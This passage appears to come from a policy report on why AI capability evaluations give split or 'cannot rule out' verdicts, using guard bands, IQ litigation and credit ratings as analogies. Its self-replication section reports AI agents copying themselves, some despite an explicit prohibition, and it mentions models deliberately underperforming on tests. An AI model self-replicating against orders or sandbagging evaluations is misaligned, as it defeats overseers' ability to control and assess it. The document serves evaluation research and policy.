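Most other settings had little effect. Rewording the instructions made no significant difference overall. Neither did removing one of the agent's tools, because the models found workarounds. For instance, they started Python from the command line when they lost the tool for running Python programs. Raising the limit on the text a model could process in each attempt from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. That result may not hold for stronger models, which kept improving with extra computing power on UK AISI's mock networks.

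Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, affected only one of the two models' scores. According to Seah and colleagues, higher temperatures lowered model E's scores and left F's unchanged. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, reports that F's scores fell and E's stayed the same. A team that relied on the summary to choose its settings could have adjusted the wrong model.

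Developers could also reach different verdicts on these challenges by using different scoring rules. Over ten attempts at each of the 79 tasks in the easier collection, model F had both successes and failures on 45 tasks, and model E did on 39. If one developer counted a task as solved after a single success and another averaged all ten attempts, the first would get a higher score from the same attempts.

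The network also tested agents for fraud and data leakage in nine languages. Human annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the same record of an agent's actions showed harm. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, and another on 23% to 41%.

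In the June study by Singapore and Korea, the AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed on less than 5% of criteria. The narrower questions probably helped, because asking whether an email contained a password leaves less room for interpretation than asking whether the agent behaved safely. But even though reviewers disputed only 0.7% of the individual judgements in Singapore's sample, those disputes affected 8.3% of the runs.

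### Shanghai's yellow lines

Published cases of two teams judging the same model against the same dangerous capability threshold are hard to find. The closest cases involve similar models, or thresholds that sound alike but differ.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) is an outside assessment of 18 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It sorts them into green, yellow and red zones. Developers should strengthen safeguards and control the release of a model in the yellow zone, and stop developing or deploying one in the red zone. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed the yellow line, describes it as a signal that a model's capabilities are approaching a dangerous level, so the line resembles Google's alert threshold more than a critical capability level.

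Shanghai AI Lab placed no model in the red zone, and none in the yellow zone for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical weapons, it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. Around the same time, OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent as High for these weapons, and Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Shanghai AI Lab cites both decisions, but it tested different models from the two companies, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The verdicts are compatible, since all three organisations were cautious about biology, but they don't confirm each other because they cover different models.

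A yellow verdict also means something different from a High verdict. For knowledge of biological hazards, the laboratory averages the model's error rates on two sets of questions and its refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. An average below 55% puts the model in the yellow zone. In the published results, o4-mini averaged 49%, which is yellow, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 57%, which is green.

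Claude Sonnet 4 stays out of the yellow zone only because it refuses about nine in ten harmful requests. Both models would be yellow if they were judged on the two error rates alone, against the same reference levels. Claude Sonnet 4 would average 11% if it had the same knowledge but never refused. OpenAI tests for its thresholds with versions of its models that almost never refuse, so it would not count the refusals that made Claude Sonnet 4 green. If the two organisations disagreed about such a model, it would be because they define the threshold differently.

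The choice of tasks could also cause a split. The laboratory used two tests of fixing faulty laboratory procedures:

| | Finding errors in procedures | Questions about failed procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.4% | 79.0% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% | 63.9% |

A team that used only the first test and set its threshold at the experts' score would place both models above it, while a team that used only the second test would place both below. Shanghai AI Lab averaged the two, and both models fell a little short of the experts. The lab also made little effort at elicitation, and it suggests that with more, the models might already have passed its threshold. A developer with better prompts and tools could therefore reach the opposite verdict on the same tasks.

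For cyberattacks, the gap between kinds of task is even wider. Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.8% on a test of security knowledge but 0% on a test in which models had to carry out attacks. The scores for o4-mini were 90.3% and 38.3%. The laboratory's yellow line for the attack test is 50%, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 41.7%.

Even one laboratory's verdicts can be hard to compare over time. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated earlier work with newer models and expanded the attack test from 15 environments to 32. A score of 45% may not represent the same ability on both versions, so the old threshold would need checking before anyone applied it to the new test.

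### Has AI crossed the line on self-replication?

The clearest conflict between research groups is over self-replication, in which an AI system makes a working copy of itself without human help. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reports that two models copied themselves in more than half of their attempts, and concludes that they had crossed a red line. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) tested models from eight families without giving them detailed instructions. According to that paper, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all treat self-replication as a top-level risk.

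Shanghai AI Lab observed even higher success rates and reached the opposite verdict. Ten of the 21 models and settings it tested copied themselves in every one of ten trials, yet it placed none of them past its red line. To cross that line, an AI agent would have to copy itself without permission and on a scale that seriously disrupts digital infrastructure. The lab considers this impossible to judge from tests in a closed environment. The two groups disagree mostly because Shanghai AI Lab bases its red line on the damage that copying could do, while the other group bases its red line on the act of copying.

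The laboratory's task may also have been easier. Its agent ran as a service on a group of computers, had a manual, and had to reduce its own workload. Starting more copies is a normal way to do that and takes one short command. For models that run on their developers' servers, such as Claude and GPT-4o, the agent did not have to copy the model's weights. A 100% success rate on this task does not show that a model could steal its own weights and set itself up elsewhere.

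The yellow line for self-replication measures something different again. The laboratory calculates

safety score = 1 − *R* × (*O* + *C*)/2

where *R* is the share of trials in which the agent copies itself, *O* is the share in which it makes more copies than the task requires, and *C* is the total number of copies, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A score below 0.4 is yellow. Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in every trial but never made more copies than it needed, so *R* is 1 and *O* is 0. Its score cannot fall below 0.5, however large *C* is. Qwen 2.5 72B also copied itself every time, but it always made too many copies, and it ended up in the yellow zone. A developer whose threshold was the ability to replicate would give the two models the same verdict.

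The laboratory's own summaries are not quite consistent. In the abstract, it places most models in the green zone and only certain reasoning models in the yellow zone. In the chapter on self-replication, it concludes that AI agents in general are in the yellow zone, and it lists Qwen 2.5 72B, which is not a reasoning model, among those past the threshold.

A single added sentence could change the results as much as a change of model. In a further experiment, the laboratory told agents that they must not use or interfere with the cluster's resources:

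| Model | Copied itself, standard instructions | Copied itself, with the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 100% | 90% |

If the threshold were 50%, two teams whose instructions differed only in this sentence would disagree about whether o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above it, even though both models were still able to copy themselves. The standard instructions come closer to testing whether a model can replicate, while adding the prohibition tests whether it will do so against orders. Both are reasonable to test, but a team looking for a dangerous capability should treat the higher figure as its result.

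*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) instead estimates the capability from a model's success rates on the separate steps of replication. The estimate then depends on how a team combines those rates. If a model completes each of five independent steps 90% of the time, its average success rate is 90%, but it would complete all five only 59% of the time. A team using a threshold of 75% would place the model above it by the average and below it by the chance of completing all five.

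More trials would not settle the dispute over self-replication, because the research groups would first have to decide whether the threshold concerns a model's ability to copy itself, its willingness to do so against instructions, or the harm the copies could cause.

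## When a test cannot rule the threshold out

Tests sometimes fail to show whether a model is above or below the threshold, and several developers now report this as a third verdict, "cannot rule out". OpenAI gave this verdict on GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI also "treated" GPT-5 as High for biology and chemistry, a wording that leaves open whether the model had reached that level.

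When a test cannot rule out that a model is above the threshold, developers usually apply the same safeguards as they would if it were. This result therefore has much the same practical effect as "above" but requires less evidence.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the stricter safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy required the safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it.

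The closest result came from a trial that compared people's plans for acquiring biological weapons with and without help from Opus 4. This trial is separate from the one with a cutoff of two described earlier. *Claude 4*, an online primer on the models, gives average scores of 63% with help and 25% without, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic's limit was 2.8, and it judged 2.53 too close to rule the threshold out. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. If that was the standard deviation across participants and each group had ten people, a model exactly at the limit would produce a ratio of 2.53 or lower more than a quarter of the time.

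Other biology tests gave mixed results. In its system card for Opus 4, Anthropic reports that the model beat the experts' average on the virology test, but so had the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the cutoff of 27. It reached human level on three of four tests of laboratory skills, but the cutoff required all four.

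Most of these scores were below their cutoffs, so the conclusion depended partly on other evidence. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly improved on Sonnet 3.7 and that outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, scored only 1.70 in the trial and did not need the stricter safeguards.

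Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined whether Anthropic's tests supported its decision on Opus 4. The tests would have been weak evidence that the model was dangerous. But Anthropic's rule required only that there be no convincing evidence that the model was safe, and a result of 2.53, close to the limit of 2.8, seems to meet that requirement.

Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need the next level of safeguards, and here it interpreted some doubtful scores differently. Outside experts had helped set a lower and an upper bound for six computational biology tasks. All the models scored clearly below the bar for ruling out the capability on four of the tasks, but on another, half the answers from the two Claude 4 models were above the lower bound. Anthropic found that models could score well by looking up published results or recalling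 them from training, without doing the analysis, and concluded that both models were still far from the capability it was worried about. Testers may still be able to rule out a capability when a score falls between the two bounds, if they can explain the score.

Anthropic applied the safeguards on Opus 4 provisionally. It planned to keep testing and said it might remove them if it found the model to be below the threshold. It also warned that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold, as one would expect, since errors are more likely there.

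### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's verdict on Astra changed within a month. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools in tests, and began monitoring its reasoning whenever it worked as an agent. OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

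On September 1, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On that version, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

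The previously unknown flaws are the most relevant evidence for the Critical threshold. But the threshold requires a model to exploit such flaws in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI did not say how many it had tested or how many would be enough. OpenAI also did not explain which result changed the verdict, or what result would have placed Astra below Critical. Another developer with the same evidence could reasonably have stayed at "cannot rule out".

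The August verdict probably had more practical effect than the September one. By September 1, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and strengthened its safeguards, which it considered sufficient for release. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities at first.

### Google's alert thresholds and Gemini 4 Argon

In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the formal name for the third verdict is "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (critical capability level). Google applies a safety margin to this decision to allow for the limits of its tests and of its understanding of the threats. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it adds safeguards.

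An alert threshold has to give warning one assessment ahead, so its margin must cover expected progress as well as measurement error. Suppose the cutoff for a critical level is 60%, scores rise by three percentage points a month and the next assessment is four months away. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 48%. If progress doubled, the threshold would have to fall to 36%. Under its framework, Google may lower an alert threshold or test more often if models improve too fast for the existing "safety buffer".

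Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, reports the same result despite a further increase in ability. Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 older hacking challenges but none of 13 newer ones. Those 13 failures don't rule out some ability on the newer challenges, since a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all 13 about one time in 18.

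Google at first could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Further analysis showed that it had not, which was the opposite of Astra's outcome. Gemini 3 Pro then did not reach even the alert threshold for these weapons, although it did better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory questions. Google had meanwhile changed its framework to focus on the harm a model would add in the real world, so the lower verdict on a stronger model may reflect the new definition more than any difference between the models.

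In October 2026, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the company's biological and cyber levels. The cyber finding went further than the alerts for earlier models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the critical and tracked levels for weapons separately, and considers whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed. Deliberate underperformance would make a model's scores too low, however many tasks Google used.

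### Guard bands

Inspectors who check products against legal limits have a similar problem, and many use a guard band. Suppose the law allows ten milligrams of a contaminant per kilogram of food, and a laboratory's measurements have a standard error of 0.5 milligrams. If the laboratory passes every batch that measures ten or less, it will pass 16% of batches that really contain 10.5. With a guard band of 0.8, it passes only batches that measure 9.2 or less. It will pass a batch exactly at the limit about 5% of the time, and a batch with 10.5 less than 1% of the time.

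The stricter pass mark is safer, but it also fails more legal batches. A batch that contains nine milligrams is legal, but the laboratory will now fail it about a third of the time, instead of 2%. In measurement, the consumer's risk is the chance of passing a product that should fail, and the producer's risk is the chance of failing one that should pass. Moving the pass mark lowers one risk and raises the other, while a more precise measurement can lower both.

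The guard band goes on the other side of the limit if the greater concern is a wrongful penalty. Police often ignore readings slightly above the speed limit so that an error in the device does not lead them to fine a driver who was not speeding.

For AI, the consumer's risk is that a dangerous model reaches the public without the safeguards it needs. The producer's risk is that a developer adds safeguards that a model does not need. Safeguards also burden users. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safety checks may interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

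On the earlier suite of 50 independent tasks with a cut of 60%, the score of a model exactly at the cut has a standard error of about 3.5 tasks. To clear such a model no more than about 5% of the time, the developer needs a guard band of 1.645 standard errors, or 11 percentage points. The model then has to score below roughly 49%, which means solving 24 tasks or fewer. The exact chance that a model at the cut scores this low is 5.7%, so a developer that wanted to stay strictly under 5% would clear only models that solved 23 or fewer. Any model above the cut is even less likely to be cleared.

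With 200 tasks, the guard band shrinks to about six points, and the developer can clear a model that scores 54%. Guard bands therefore give developers a reason to test more thoroughly, because a better test lets them clear models with higher scores. Without a guard band, a developer could benefit from a small, noisy suite, because a model slightly above the cut would be more likely to pass by luck.

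The same calculation fits Anthropic's two decisions in 2025. Under the assumptions used above for the biological weapons trial, if the guard band were set so that a model at the limit of 2.8 passed only 5% of the time, the pass mark would be about 2.0. Claude Sonnet 4, at 1.70, would pass, but Claude Opus 4, at 2.53, would not.

These calculations cover only random error. In the first section's example, a better scaffold raised a model's true score by five tasks, which would use up most of a guard band of six. A developer that suspects poor elicitation needs a wider guard band, and it has to base the extra width on judgement or on how much better methods have raised scores in the past.

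### Two boundaries instead of one

A developer can put a guard band on each side of the cutoff score and report that it cannot rule the threshold out when a model scores inside either band. On the 50-task suite, the developer would place a model below the threshold if it solves 24 tasks or fewer and above it if it solves 36 or more. For any score from 25 to 35, the developer could not rule the threshold out.

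| True success rate | Below | Cannot rule out | Above | Chance that two verdicts agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.10 | under 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.55 | under 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 65% | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| 70% | under 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 80% | under 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The third verdict helps most for models whose true success rate is at the cutoff. When such a model is tested twice, the chance that the two verdicts agree rises from 51% to 80%. But the third verdict also creates two new boundaries, and models near either one get inconsistent verdicts. Agreement falls from 82% to 50% for a model with a true success rate of 50%, and from 91% to 50% for a model with a true success rate of 70%. A regulator who wanted only matching verdicts would therefore gain little from the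 change.

The best argument for the third verdict is that its errors do less harm. If "cannot rule out" and "above" lead to the same safeguards, only the lower boundary affects what the developer has to do. A model with a true rate of 60% would then get safeguards 94% of the time, up from 56% with a single cut. A model with a true rate of 50%, which does not need safeguards, would get them 56% of the time, up from 10%. The least certain verdicts would be for models below the threshold, where an error leads to unnecessary safeguards rather than missing ones.

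Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad each kind of error is. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 19 times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 5%. If it is only three times as bad, the chance has to exceed 25%, so the developer should use a narrower guard band. For weapons that could kill thousands of people, a ratio well above 19 seems reasonable for safeguards that block a small range of requests. A ratio that high is harder to justify for a measure such as halting all work on a model.

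The upper boundary still matters if the developer treats the two verdicts differently, for example by promising to remove safeguards from a doubtful model after further tests. Whether a model near that boundary keeps its safeguards could then depend on chance.

### When every new model is in the middle

The third verdict, that a test cannot rule the threshold out, is most useful when few models receive it. It may become common because many tests can only rule a capability out, and models eventually pass them. One test that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 required the model to write an efficient program for removing near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic took success in fewer than 20% of attempts to mean that a model could not yet do software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (33%) and Claude Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (28%), so Anthropic concluded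 that the test could no longer rule the capability out. If models pass several such tests before a developer has harder ones, the developer will be unable to rule the capability out for any new model, even one that lacks it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* acknowledges that the company's thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models had clearly approached the thresholds, but Anthropic remained quite uncertain whether any had definitively passed them, and it did not think the science of testing was developed enough to settle the question.

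If every new model gets the verdict "cannot rule out", all the developers' verdicts match, but we learn nothing about their tests from the agreement. Kappa cannot be calculated, because chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. Models that get this verdict can also differ greatly in how likely they are to be above the threshold. Suppose that before testing, every true success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Two models that solve 25 and 35 of the 50 tasks would both get this verdict, although the first has about a 7% chance of being above the 60% cut and the second has about a 92% chance.

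Applying the same safeguards to every new model might still be the right policy for a while if they are cheap and the danger is severe. But a developer that already has to use them has less reason to pay for better tests, and may prefer not to learn that its model is definitely above the threshold if that would bring further requirements. A regulator could counter this by requiring the developer to publish the score behind the verdict and to repeat the assessment with harder tasks by a fixed date.

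When a test cannot rule out a threshold, evaluators can compare the model with the previous one, but this can miss gradual progress. Anthropic made this comparison on a set of creative biology questions that had no clear cutoff score. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, a difference well within the margins of error, and Anthropic treated the similar scores as weak evidence against a large jump in ability. It declined to rely heavily on the comparison because a series of small gains can carry models past a threshold without any single step looking important. Five gains the size of the one between these two models would raise the average score by 0.20.

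### Two developers in doubt

Two developers that both give the verdict "cannot rule out" may have quite different reasons for doubt:

| Model and threshold | Source of the doubt | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons | A trial result near the limit and clear gains over an older model | Provisional safeguards while tests continued |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, weapons | First assessment not conclusive | Further analysis placed it below |
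| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity | No definitive evidence either way | The safeguards for a High model |
| Astra, Critical in cybersecurity | Strong results from a few days of tests | Further tests placed it above |

The doubt about Astra came early in its assessment, and more testing resolved it within weeks. More testing may not help if the existing tests are too easy or the developer has not decided what its threshold means. A regulator needs to know which of these problems a developer has before deciding how long to wait for a clearer answer.

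Developers can also differ in how much risk they accept. Suppose two use the same 50 tasks and the same cut of 60%, but one accepts a 6% chance of clearing a model exactly at the cut and the other accepts 16%. The first clears models that solve up to 24 tasks, and the second clears those that solve up to 26. A model that solves 26 therefore gets "cannot rule out" from the first developer and "below" from the second, although they agree about the score, the threshold and the size of the error.

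The number of tasks can also change the verdict. If a third developer accepts a risk of about 5% but uses 200 tasks, it can clear a model that scores 52%, while the first developer cannot. Both verdicts are reasonable because the third developer has more evidence. The first developer could resolve the difference by running more tasks, whereas developers with different risk tolerances would have to agree on a common one.

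None of the verdicts on Claude Opus 4, Astra or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think included the probability that the tests would clear a model at the threshold. Developers could publish this probability for any test suite with a fixed cut score.

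## Rules for split verdicts

When one test suite places a model above a threshold and another places it below, a regulator needs a rule to decide which verdict counts. It should choose the rule in advance, because after a split the developer will argue for the suite that cleared its model.

Suppose that each suite misses 20% of dangerous models (those really above the threshold) and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and that the suites' errors are independent. The possible rules have these error rates:

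| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Other models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One suite alone | 20% | 10% |
| Above if either of two suites flags the model | 4% | 19% |
| Above only if both flag it | 36% | 1% |
| Majority of three suites | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Two suites, and a third only after a split | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Average score on two suites | 11.7% | 3.5% |

The "either" rule misses a dangerous model only if both suites miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But it wrongly flags 19% of safe models, because both suites clear a safe model only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The "both" rule almost eliminates false alarms but misses more than a third of dangerous models.

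Running a third suite only when the first two disagree gives the same verdicts as running all three and taking the majority, because the third result cannot change the majority when the first two agree. It also requires fewer tests, since only 32% of dangerous models and 18% of the others would need the third suite.

The figures for averaging assume normally distributed errors, one true score for all dangerous models and a lower one for all the others. Averaging two scores makes the standard error about 30% smaller, so the regulator misses fewer dangerous models and wrongly flags fewer of the others. If the regulator lowered the cut on the average until it missed only 4% of dangerous models, as the "either" rule does, it would wrongly flag about 10.5% of the others, compared with 19% under the "either" rule. Averaging does better because it uses how far each score is from the cut. But unlike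 the other rules, it requires the two suites to have comparable units, at least near the cut.

The best rule depends on how bad each error is. If ten of 100 models are dangerous, about 19 get split verdicts, and about three of those 19 are dangerous. Adding safeguards to all 19 is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than about five times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards. If a third suite flags a model with a split verdict, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 16% to 61%, and if it clears the model, the chance falls to 4%. A regulator could require safeguards as soon as the verdicts split and let the developer remove them if a third suite cleared the model. This rule would be too lenient if missing a dangerous model were more than about 23 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards.

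The right rule also depends on why the tests disagree. If the cuts are misaligned, the "either" rule amounts to using the stricter cut and the "both" rule to using the more lenient one, so the regulator should align the cuts first. If the tests can only underestimate a model, the "either" rule causes no false alarms, and the regulator should always use it.

### Weaknesses that both suites share

The fall in misses from 20% to 4% depends on the suites making different mistakes. If each suite misses a share *m* of dangerous models, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, both suites miss

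*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

of them. With *m* at 0.2, the "either" rule misses 4% if *r* is 0, 12% if *r* is 0.5 and 20% if *r* is 1. In the last case, the second suite detects nothing that the first one missed.

Poor elicitation can easily produce such a correlation. Suppose that one dangerous model in ten shows its ability only with a scaffold that neither team has tried, so both suites miss it. If each suite also independently misses 11% of the other dangerous models, it misses 20% overall, as before, but the "either" rule now misses 11%. A third suite with the same weakness would lower this only to about 10%, while raising the false alarm rate from 19% to 27%.

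For the second suite, a regulator should look for a team that uses different elicitation methods. New tasks run with the same scaffold may help much less.

### Five IQ scores just above 70

American courts have a similar problem in deciding whom a state may execute. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disability but left the definition to the states. Alabama's definition requires an IQ of 70 or below, significant difficulties in everyday life, and signs of both before age 18.

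Florida courts used to reject a claim of intellectual disability without hearing other evidence unless the defendant had scored 70 or below on an IQ test. In *Hall v. Florida*, the Supreme Court of the United States (2014) ruled that a defendant whose score is within the test's margin of error must be able to present further evidence. With a standard error of 2.5 points, a margin of two standard errors extends to 75. The decision in effect put a guard band above 70, but a score inside the band leads to a wider inquiry rather than settling the case.

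The Court did not decide how to combine several scores. That question came up in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the case of Joseph Smith, whom an Alabama court had sentenced to death for murder. His five scores were 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. In May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without answering the question, which left in place a lower court's finding that he was intellectually disabled. The justices' separate opinions discuss several methods, which give different results for Smith:

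| Method | Result | Is it above 70? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score minus its standard error | 69 | No |
| Median | 74 | Yes |
| Average | 74.6 | Yes |
| Highest score | 78 | Yes |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.9 | 73.5 (95% interval 70.8 to 76.3) | Yes |
| Composite, if they correlate at 0.8 | 72.3 (69.4 to 75.2) | Uncertain |
| All the scores together with other evidence | No single number | The court found him disabled |

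A composite compares a person's results on all the tests together with those of the general population. For *n* tests on the IQ scale with a correlation of *r* between each pair, it is

100 + *D* / √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*)

where *D* is the sum of the differences between each score and 100, here −127. Smith's composite is lower than his average because it is rarer to score around 74 on five tests than on one. The intervals in the table assume a standard error of three points on each test and independent errors.

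Justice Alito, in a dissent that three other justices joined in whole or in part, would let courts use a composite, the median or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster, and reject a claim on the basis of IQ alone if the result was clearly above 70. None of the experts in the case had calculated a composite for Smith. Even a composite might not have settled the question, because the answer depends on how closely the tests correlate, as the table shows.

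Alito mainly objected to the first method in the table, which he thought the appeals court had used in 2023. His statistical objection is sound because the method, like the "either" rule, produces more false positives as the number of tests grows. Suppose a person has a true IQ of 75 and each test has a standard error of three points. Subtracting three from a single score gives 70 or lower about 25% of the time. With five tests, the chance that this happens for at least one score is 77%.

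The appeals court later said it had considered all the evidence together, and Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, defended this holistic approach. She noted that even Alabama did not claim that courts had to use a particular formula, and she cited professional bodies that advise clinicians to consider a person's daily functioning when scores are close to the boundary. But Alito pointed out that, by the lower courts' own account, the outcome depended largely on which expert the judge believed. Two judges could reach opposite verdicts from the same five scores, and so could two AI developers assessing the same test results holistically.

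The justices also disagreed about whether errors tend to make IQ scores too low or too high. Alito argued that anxiety, tiredness and deliberate underperformance lower scores while nothing raises them, so the higher scores are probably more accurate. Sotomayor cited experts who reject this view and think a true score may be lower than all the reported scores. In AI testing, there is usually good reason to give the higher score more weight, because poor elicitation can make a model score below its actual ability.

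Relying on the highest score would be cautious for AI, because it leads to more safeguards, but it would make Smith's execution more likely. The burden of proof is different too. Smith had to prove that his IQ was 70 or below, whereas some AI policies require safeguards until the developer shows that a model is below the threshold. IQ tests also share a scale, with norms and error estimates from large samples of people. AI developers have nothing similar, so they could not yet calculate a trustworthy composite score.

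### Split credit ratings

Bank regulators have a written rule for disagreements between credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Banks must hold more capital against riskier loans and bonds, and regulators in many countries use ratings to set each one's risk weight. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach*, part of an international standard, if a loan or bond has two ratings that lead to different risk weights, the bank must use the higher weight. If it has three or more ratings, the bank must use the higher of the two lowest weights.

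For example, if a bank's two ratings lead to weights of 50% and 100%, it must use 100%. If a third rating leads to 20%, the bank can use 50%, the higher of the two lowest weights.

Applied to AI verdicts, this rule is the "either" rule for two suites and a majority vote for three. With five suites, any two could clear a model even if the other three flagged it. If each suite independently missed 20% of dangerous models, the rule would miss 4% with two suites, 10% with three and 26% with five. Regulators should not copy a rule designed for a few large rating agencies if developers have many suites to choose from.

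*Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2009) studied how a similar rule affected American corporate bonds between 2000 and 2008. Moody's and S&P rated nearly all large bond issues, and Fitch often supplied a third rating. Investors' rules typically used the lower of two ratings or the middle of three, so a third rating could improve a bond's classification but never worsen it. Fitch's rating improved the classification in about 25% of the cases where it was added.

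Fitch's rating mattered most when Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, the category that many institutions require. Bonds that Fitch then rated investment grade had yields about 0.4 percentage points lower than those it did not, a difference of $2 million a year in interest on a $500 million bond. Because Fitch's ratings added little to the other two agencies' predictions of default, Bongaerts and colleagues concluded that issuers wanted the third rating mainly for its regulatory effect. A developer with a split verdict would also have a regulatory reason to order a third test, even if the test was a poor one.

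Issuers can also shop for ratings by publishing only the favourable ones. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) examined about 28,000 rated slices of pooled debt, many of them backed by mortgages. After adjusting for the type and year of each slice, it found that slices with only one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded later. Among slices that started with the top rating, AAA, the difference was 13.8 points. Both results are consistent with shopping, but they depend on the adjustment. In the unadjusted data, agencies downgraded 13% of slices with one rating, 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three.

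A second credit rating did not always protect investors much. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA slices of one complex kind of pooled debt defaulted more often when both Moody's and S&P had rated them than when only one had. The agencies raised ratings beyond what their own models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. He, Qian and Strahan (2016) report in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* that 93% of AAA mortgage securities had two or three AAA ratings, and that those ratings agreed 97% of the time. They interpret this as agencies giving investors the matching ratings they required.

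The agencies also made the same mistakes. Benmelech and Dlugosz report correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between the agencies' ratings, and argue that the agencies' models underestimated how many borrowers could default at once in a bad economy. Anyone who took the agreement as evidence that the ratings were accurate would have been badly misled.

Enough bonds default for researchers to check the ratings. Catastrophes caused by AI are too rare to check capability tests this way, so a lenient suite of tests could go unnoticed for longer. AI developers also have more control over their test results than bond issuers have over their ratings, since developers often build and run the tests themselves.

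### Choosing a lenient suite

A developer that may choose among several suites after seeing the results can clear a model that most of them would flag. If the model is exactly at the cut, each suite has an even chance of placing it below. With *k* suites and independent errors, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.5^*k*

which is 50% for one suite, 75% for two, 88% for three and 97% for five. The developer then reports only the favourable verdict. A model whose true score is one standard error above the cut on every suite has a 16% chance of a "below" verdict from one suite, but a 40% chance of at least one such verdict from three.

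The suites' errors will probably be correlated, so a developer gains less by shopping for a favorable suite. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5, a model exactly at the cut has a 75% chance of scoring below it on at least one of three suites, compared with 88% if the errors are independent. Shared weaknesses also make a second suite less useful to a cautious regulator.

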